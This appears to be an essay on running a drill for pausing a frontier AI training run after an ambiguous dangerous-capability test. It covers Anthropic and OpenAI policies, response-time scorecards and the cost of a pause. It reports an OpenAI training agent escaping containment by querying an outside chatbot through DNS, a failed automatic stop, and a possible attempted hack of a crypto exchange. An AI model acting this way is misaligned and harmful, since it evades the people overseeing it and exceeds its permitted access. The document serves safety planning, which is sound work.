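On Saturday morning, outside specialists report that plans written with the model's help are no better than plans written with the previous model. However, the model refused about a fifth of the questions, so the test may understate its abilities. The research lead, who expected a false alarm, wants to continue training, but the head of safety wants a third test.

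Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would have treated a doubtful case as though the model had crossed the threshold. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) use their judgement. If they decide the model has crossed the threshold, Anthropic plans to apply its existing kind of protections to more uses, work out the most worrying routes to a weapon and share policy recommendations with governments, but it does not promise to pause.

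At OpenAI, the SAG decides whether the threshold has been met. A firm Critical rating means a halt, but if the SAG says only that it cannot rule Critical out, the players face the same gap OpenAI faced over Astra. They would also need to check which version of the framework they are using, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it.

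The strange questions sent to the internal checkpoint settle the argument, though they probably shouldn't. A possible thief in the company's systems is a good reason to restrict access, but not evidence that the model can design a weapon. The on-call engineer disables the account in four minutes without asking anyone, and nobody objects. Cutting off all 600 users is harder because the safety team uses the checkpoint too. By 16:40 the head of safety and the chief executive, who landed that morning, have agreed to pause the run and limit the checkpoint to testers. An evaluator should record that the players decided for a reason unrelated to the original warning.

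The engineer stops the run at 16:52. The organisers have set the stand-in run to restart from its last saved checkpoint, as training software may do after a fault, and nobody notices until the organisers tell staff at 17:00. Staff then find the automatic restart and disable it by 18:25, an hour and 45 minutes after the decision to stop the run.

A real failure of this kind happened at OpenAI on September 20, 2026. An agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot through the service that looks up internet addresses. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, five times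 the half-hour limit OpenAI had set in August for the most serious alerts.

### Sunday to Tuesday: a rival, a leak and a request to restart

After the rival's launch, the head of product argues that a delay would no longer protect anyone. Under Anthropic's policy, a risk report that relies heavily on this argument needs the approval of the board and the LTBT. But a model released between reports may need only a shorter analysis of its own, and the policy doesn't make clear whether the two bodies must approve that too. The players could lose customers to the rival while they debate which document they are writing.

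OpenAI's chief executive could lower the required safeguards if certain conditions were met, including that the rival's model really is comparable. The players cannot establish that by Sunday evening. The organisers deliberately left it open because a launch announcement shows very little about what a model can do in biology.

When the journalist calls on Monday, the company has to decide whether to tell the government first. The reporting laws probably don't require the company to tell anyone about a test result. The head of product wants to find the source of the leak. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public, so players using its rules should at least check whether the source was a worried colleague. The player handling the call drafts an honest statement in 40 minutes, then waits three hours for approval and misses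 the deadline.

By Tuesday the testers have tried a version of the model that rarely refuses. It scores 46%, which is below the alert score but well above the earlier 31%. The research lead asks to restart. At OpenAI the training team would have to revise its safety case. According to 卜, someone from another team must then write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team must reply. This is a good procedure for a restart because it gives one person the job of disagreeing. OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI cannot yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, so the reviewers would still have to use judgement. In the drill, the reviewers ask for two more days of tests and let the run resume on Thursday afternoon, five days after the pause.

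### The scorecard

| Measure | Target | Result in the drill | Real comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first signal to a person with authority | 1 hour | 2 hours 50 minutes | OpenAI staff acknowledged the September 20 alert in 3 minutes, but it is unclear whether that person could stop the run |
| From the first signal to a decision | 4 hours | 24 hours 10 minutes | OpenAI decided about Astra overnight, after a few days of results |
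| From the decision to a complete stop | 10 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes | About 2.5 hours on September 20, counted from the alert |
| Players who name the same decider | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | None known |

The organisers set the targets before the drill so that nobody can decide afterwards that 24 hours was good enough. Four hours is too short to establish what the model can do, but it should be long enough to decide whether to pause training while people find out.

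Time to a complete stop should include the search for other copies. The 35-second halt that OpenAI describes would easily meet the target for any job connected to its central control system. Most of the remaining delay comes from people. In this drill the company took more than 24 hours to reach a decision and less than two hours to carry it out, so halting jobs faster would have made little difference.

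Agreement among the players is the easiest of these measures to collect, since it needs only eight slips of paper. The organisers should also compare the answers with the company's internal rules, because all eight players might name the wrong person.

### What a five-day pause is worth

If each day of a pause costs the company $4 million in idle chips and another $16 million from the delayed launch, a five-day pause costs $100 million.

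The expected harm of continuing for those five days is the chance that the ability is real, times the chance that continuing would then lead to a disaster that the pause would have prevented, times the size of the disaster. Suppose the disaster would do $200 billion of damage, in the range OpenAI calls severe. Suppose also that after two conflicting tests, the players put the chance that the ability is real at 25%. The chance of a preventable disaster is much harder to estimate. The model won't be on sale that week, so the danger comes mainly from theft of the weights, misuse by an insider or something the model does by itself.

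| Chance of a preventable disaster, if the ability is real | Expected harm of continuing | Is a $100 million pause worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.25 × 0.01 × $200 billion = $500 million | Yes, five times over |
| 1 in 500 | 0.25 × 0.002 × $200 billion = $100 million | Exactly break-even |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.25 × 0.0001 × $200 billion = $5 million | No |

A sensible person could hold either extreme view, and none of the company's tests can show who is right. Better evidence about the model's ability in biology wouldn't necessarily help either. With an estimate of 1 in 10,000, the expected harm would be only $20 million even if everyone were certain the ability was real. The players should write down their estimates before discussing them. If the estimates differ by a factor of 100, the chief executive needs to know that before seeing an average.

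The calculation also gives the research lead a reasonable argument. If the company spent $5 million to restrict the checkpoint to testers and tighten security around the weights, and this removed four-fifths of the risk, the expected harm at a probability of 1 in 100 would fall from $500 million to $100 million. Pausing the run as well would then be only just worthwhile. The head of safety could reply that the calculation covers five days and leaves out the release. If training continues, the company will reach its launch date with a more capable model and less time to test it.

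The break-even chance also depends on whose losses the company counts. If it counts only its own, and a disaster would cost it only $5 billion, the break-even chance rises from 1 in 500 to 8 in 100. An executive using that figure could reject the pause at every value in the table without making an arithmetic error.

Stopping a run can lead the developer to abandon it, which costs more than a delay. After the September 20 incident, OpenAI halted training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models, and it decided not to resume training the model involved. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that it planned a new run with further alignment improvements. In the drill, abandoning the first 15 days of training would waste another $60 million in computing, and the research lead would certainly raise that loss.

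### What only a live drill would find

In a discussion, someone would have asked what happens after a serious alert, and an engineer would have answered that the run stops automatically. At OpenAI that answer would have been wrong on September 20, and the discussion would probably not have exposed the error. The company could have found it by setting off a harmless alert on a small run and checking whether the run stopped.

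The way staff responded to the alert also needs testing. Under OpenAI's later guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. That rule alone would not have stopped the September run, because somebody acknowledged the alert within three minutes. A good live drill would include a player who acknowledges the alert and then does nothing else.

Organisers should extend the search beyond the run that caused the alarm. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not replied to questions about it. Whether or not that was a separate incident, staff who have stopped one model need a way to find out what the others are doing.

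Governments are becoming interested in tests of this kind. Stan reports that two days before the September incident, California's governor ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models and check regularly that it works. The regular checks matter most, because OpenAI already had an automatic stop and it failed. These checks would need to include cloud companies, since a developer may not control every data centre where its model runs.

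The company would do better to discuss what "cannot rule out" means, and how much a rival's launch should matter, before it runs a live drill. People who are paged during dinner won't think very carefully about either question. The company can write down its answers beforehand and use the drill to test whether people follow them outside working hours.

### How a drill becomes theatre

Announcing the date is the easiest way to spoil this drill. The head of testing would keep his phone nearby, the chief executive would name a substitute before boarding, and the company would score well without learning much. The organisers need the chief executive's permission, but they can ask for permission covering a three-month period and choose the weekend themselves.

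Players also learn what kind of ending to expect. If the model always turns out to be dangerous, they will pause at once and appear to have judged well. The organisers could draw the ending by lot from three possibilities: the ability is real, the score came from a software fault, or nobody ever finds out which. Evaluators would then judge each decision by what the players knew when they made it, as the NRC's inspectors do.

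Commercial pressure is the hardest thing to imitate, since everyone knows that the $100 million is imaginary. The company could make a small part of the cost real by pausing its actual training run for ten minutes. At $4 million a day, the idle chips would cost about $28,000, plus the cost of restarting them. If the research lead keeps postponing the pause, the organisers will have found a reluctance to stop training that an imaginary pause would not have revealed.

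Each correction in the after-action report needs an owner and a date, because the company could waste the drill by simply filing the results away. For instance, an engineer might have to find out by Friday why the run restarted. A few months later, the organisers can repeat the failed parts with different people on call. Six of the eight players failed to name the head of safety during the drill and have since learned the answer, so asking the same eight again would mainly test their memory.
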